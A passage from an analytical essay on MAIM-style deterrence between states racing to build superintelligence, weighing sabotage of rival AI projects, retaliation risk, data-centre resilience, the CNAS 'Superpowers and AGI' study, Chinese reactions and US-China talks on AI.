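MAIM assumes that a state racing for dominance expects its rivals to sabotage its project. If that state can frighten its rivals out of attacking, it has much less reason to hold back. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, consider this the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM's threats. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

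Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, not retaliation. This addresses the complaint that MAIM differs from MAD, but not the complaint that fear of retaliation could stop the saboteur. One of their examples supports that second complaint. To show that deterrence can work without precise red lines, they note that American generals have indicated they would use nuclear force against sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems eager to find out where the line is. If that threat protects the American power grid, it might protect an American AI project too.

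Another objection is that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may decide to race and hope for the best. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this argument in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. David Abecassis of MIRI similarly doubts that the losses from sabotage would be enough to deter a determined state.

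Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can threaten particular methods instead of AI development as a whole. They have in mind an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. A state could then abandon the riskiest route to superintelligence and keep the rest of its AI programme.

If halting leaves a state with nothing, it does better to race unless sabotage is certain. If a slower, permitted path would keep 60 per cent of the project's value, the state should hold back once the chance of losing everything to sabotage exceeds 40 per cent. But if that chance is 60 per cent and the state's threats of retaliation halve it to 30, racing becomes the better choice again. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer therefore works only if the saboteur is willing to accept retaliation.

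The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence, and describe sabotage as self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. The norms at the time of an attack matter because the victim and its allies are more likely to support retaliation if they see no threat in the project.

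Rehman and colleagues also fear attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but attribute it to the race itself. They are right that states might sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to attack when it sees a specified danger may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

Iran is a weaker precedent for their argument than it was when they wrote in September 2025. At that time, Iran's main reply to the United States had been to fire a few missiles at an evacuated air base. In the war of 2026, Iran struck Gulf data centres and closed the Strait of Hormuz, although it had no nuclear weapons and could not bomb American cities.

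Delaney gives another reason to doubt threats of sabotage between nuclear powers. He thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces completely, because a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Dozens of warheads might survive. The trailing state would then have less reason to sabotage the leader, because it could still defend itself after losing the race, and both sides would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Delaney nevertheless thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. He puts the chance of an American retreat at 60 per cent, so his whole chain of reasoning has at most a 42 per cent chance of holding, even if China were certain to attack.

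Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its AI project, and conceals the project's progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The promise would be hard to believe for small attacks, since few rivals would expect a nuclear power to start a war over a corrupted training run. It could also pressure the government to retaliate after a false alarm, because backing down from an explicit threat is politically damaging at home.

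### If sabotage cannot delay a project for long

A state may not need to threaten retaliation if it can make sabotage ineffective. Wildeford and Delaney argue that cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development, and that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere or put computers underground.

Growth in compute also helps a state recover. Suppose a state's compute triples every year, close to the recent worldwide rate, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of what it has. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the state is back to its earlier level in about seven months. After a year it has 70 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had, which puts it about four months behind schedule. After two years it is little more than one month behind. The state would also lose the research it could have done in the meantime, but the attack would fall far short of stopping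 it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are much easier to damage than this suggests. Leading data centres are too large and produce too much heat to build underground easily. Powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, which would remove the main assumption in the calculation above. Security at most AI companies is lax, and fixing it would take time that a company in a race doesn't want to lose. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

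The disagreement arises partly because Hendrycks and Khoja describe projects as they are now, while Wildeford and Delaney include defences that nobody has yet built for a leading project. The cheaper defences, such as spare copies of model weights, are already available, but they protect a project more against losing its data than against losing its chips.

Good defences greatly reduce how much retaliation the defender has to threaten. If they cut the delay in the original example from 6 months to 2, the attack is no longer worthwhile once retaliation is more than 25 per cent likely. The defender can also absorb an attack that gets through.

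A well-defended project leaves an attacker with worse options. The attacker could strike repeatedly, hit many sites at once or cut off the supply of chips, but each would give the victim more reason to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A rival may also decide to attack before the defences are finished. If a state hardens its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation that its intentions are belligerent.

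RAND researchers have proposed strategies that rely on resilience instead of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a similar strategy. These strategies avoid provoking retaliation, but they do little to stop a reckless project in another country.

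### The CNAS study and the reaction in China

On 27 August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. *Superpowers and AGI* assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how the United States and China would respond. It recommends an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese project, preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and diplomatic channels with China.

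In the study, the risk of retaliation depends on the kind of attack. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (Developpez.com) reports that Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The record of cyberattacks between rivals fits his view of cyberattacks, but almost none of those attacks threatened anything as valuable as AGI.

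The study's conclusions give a government little reason to accept such risks. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state might fail to turn it into wealth and military power. He also doubts that AGI is as central to China's AI community as it is to Silicon Valley's. If he is right, an American attack could start a war over a project that was neither decisive nor China's main aim.

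Most of the criticism was about bombing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking Chinese data centres over how China might one day use them the height of recklessness, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. This is a strong objection to a strike but a weaker one to an exercise, which could lead officials to the same conclusion without anyone being hurt.

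Chinese commentators were angry, but did not say how China would respond to an attack. Kankan News (2026), a Shanghai outlet, quoted Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI research institute, who compared AGI to the internet, as a base for almost all future technology, and said it was nothing like a nuclear weapon. He thought the report showed American impatience. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, accused CNAS of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. A longer version on Chinesepress.com (2026), a Chinese-language site in Canada, conceded that a think tank's report was not American policy, but said that discussing strikes openly poisoned the atmosphere and that competition in technology was no reason to declare war.

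These views come from an expert and media commentators, and there appears to be no publicly known official statement of how China would respond to an attack on an AI project. Beijing therefore remains free to choose a small response, but an American planner has no sound basis for the 70 per cent in the example. The comments do suggest how China might present an attack to its public. If AGI resembles the internet, a strike on it is an attack on the whole economy, and a government that said so would find it harder to defend a token response.

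### Ways to limit an exchange

Declared thresholds could tell a racing state which activities would lead to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the threshold and consider "AGI" too vague to be useful. That vagueness is a problem for any plan to intervene against Chinese AGI, especially since Stokes accepts that its arrival may not be sudden or observable. Abecassis objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have time to use only its fastest weapons, which are also the most likely to start a war.

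A victim could also declare which attacks it would retaliate against. A precise declaration would reduce misunderstandings, but attackers would learn from it how much damage they could do without provoking retaliation. Keeping the declaration vague would avoid this problem but would make mistakes more likely.

Building data centres far from cities reduces the pressure to retaliate, which can make sabotage more tempting. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes American campuses that include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed one on 40,000 acres of rural Utah. An attack on such a site could destroy a great deal of compute while killing few people. In the original example, if remoteness cuts the chance of retaliation from 70 to 50 per cent, the attacker's expected gain rises from 0.4 to 2 months. Remote sites therefore need better defences than their distance from voters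 might suggest.

A pledge not to attack makes sabotage less attractive if breaking it makes retaliation more likely. A rise in the probability of retaliation from 70 to 80 per cent would turn the attacker's expected gain into a loss. India and Pakistan have kept a pledge not to attack each other's nuclear sites since 1988, though their ability to punish each other severely may also explain their restraint.

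The United States and China have begun talks in which they could discuss such a pledge. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. As of early September, they were due to discuss AI again later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington (CNAS, 2026). Stokes said the best he hoped for was that both sides would find the talks constructive.

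Such a channel could be useful even without a treaty. One government could show the other that a damaged training run had an innocent cause, or say that its retaliation was over, as Iran told the United States in April 2024. To show an innocent cause, American officials would need technical evidence from private companies, which may not want to share it with their own government, let alone with China's. The two governments would have to settle in advance who may release such evidence and how quickly.
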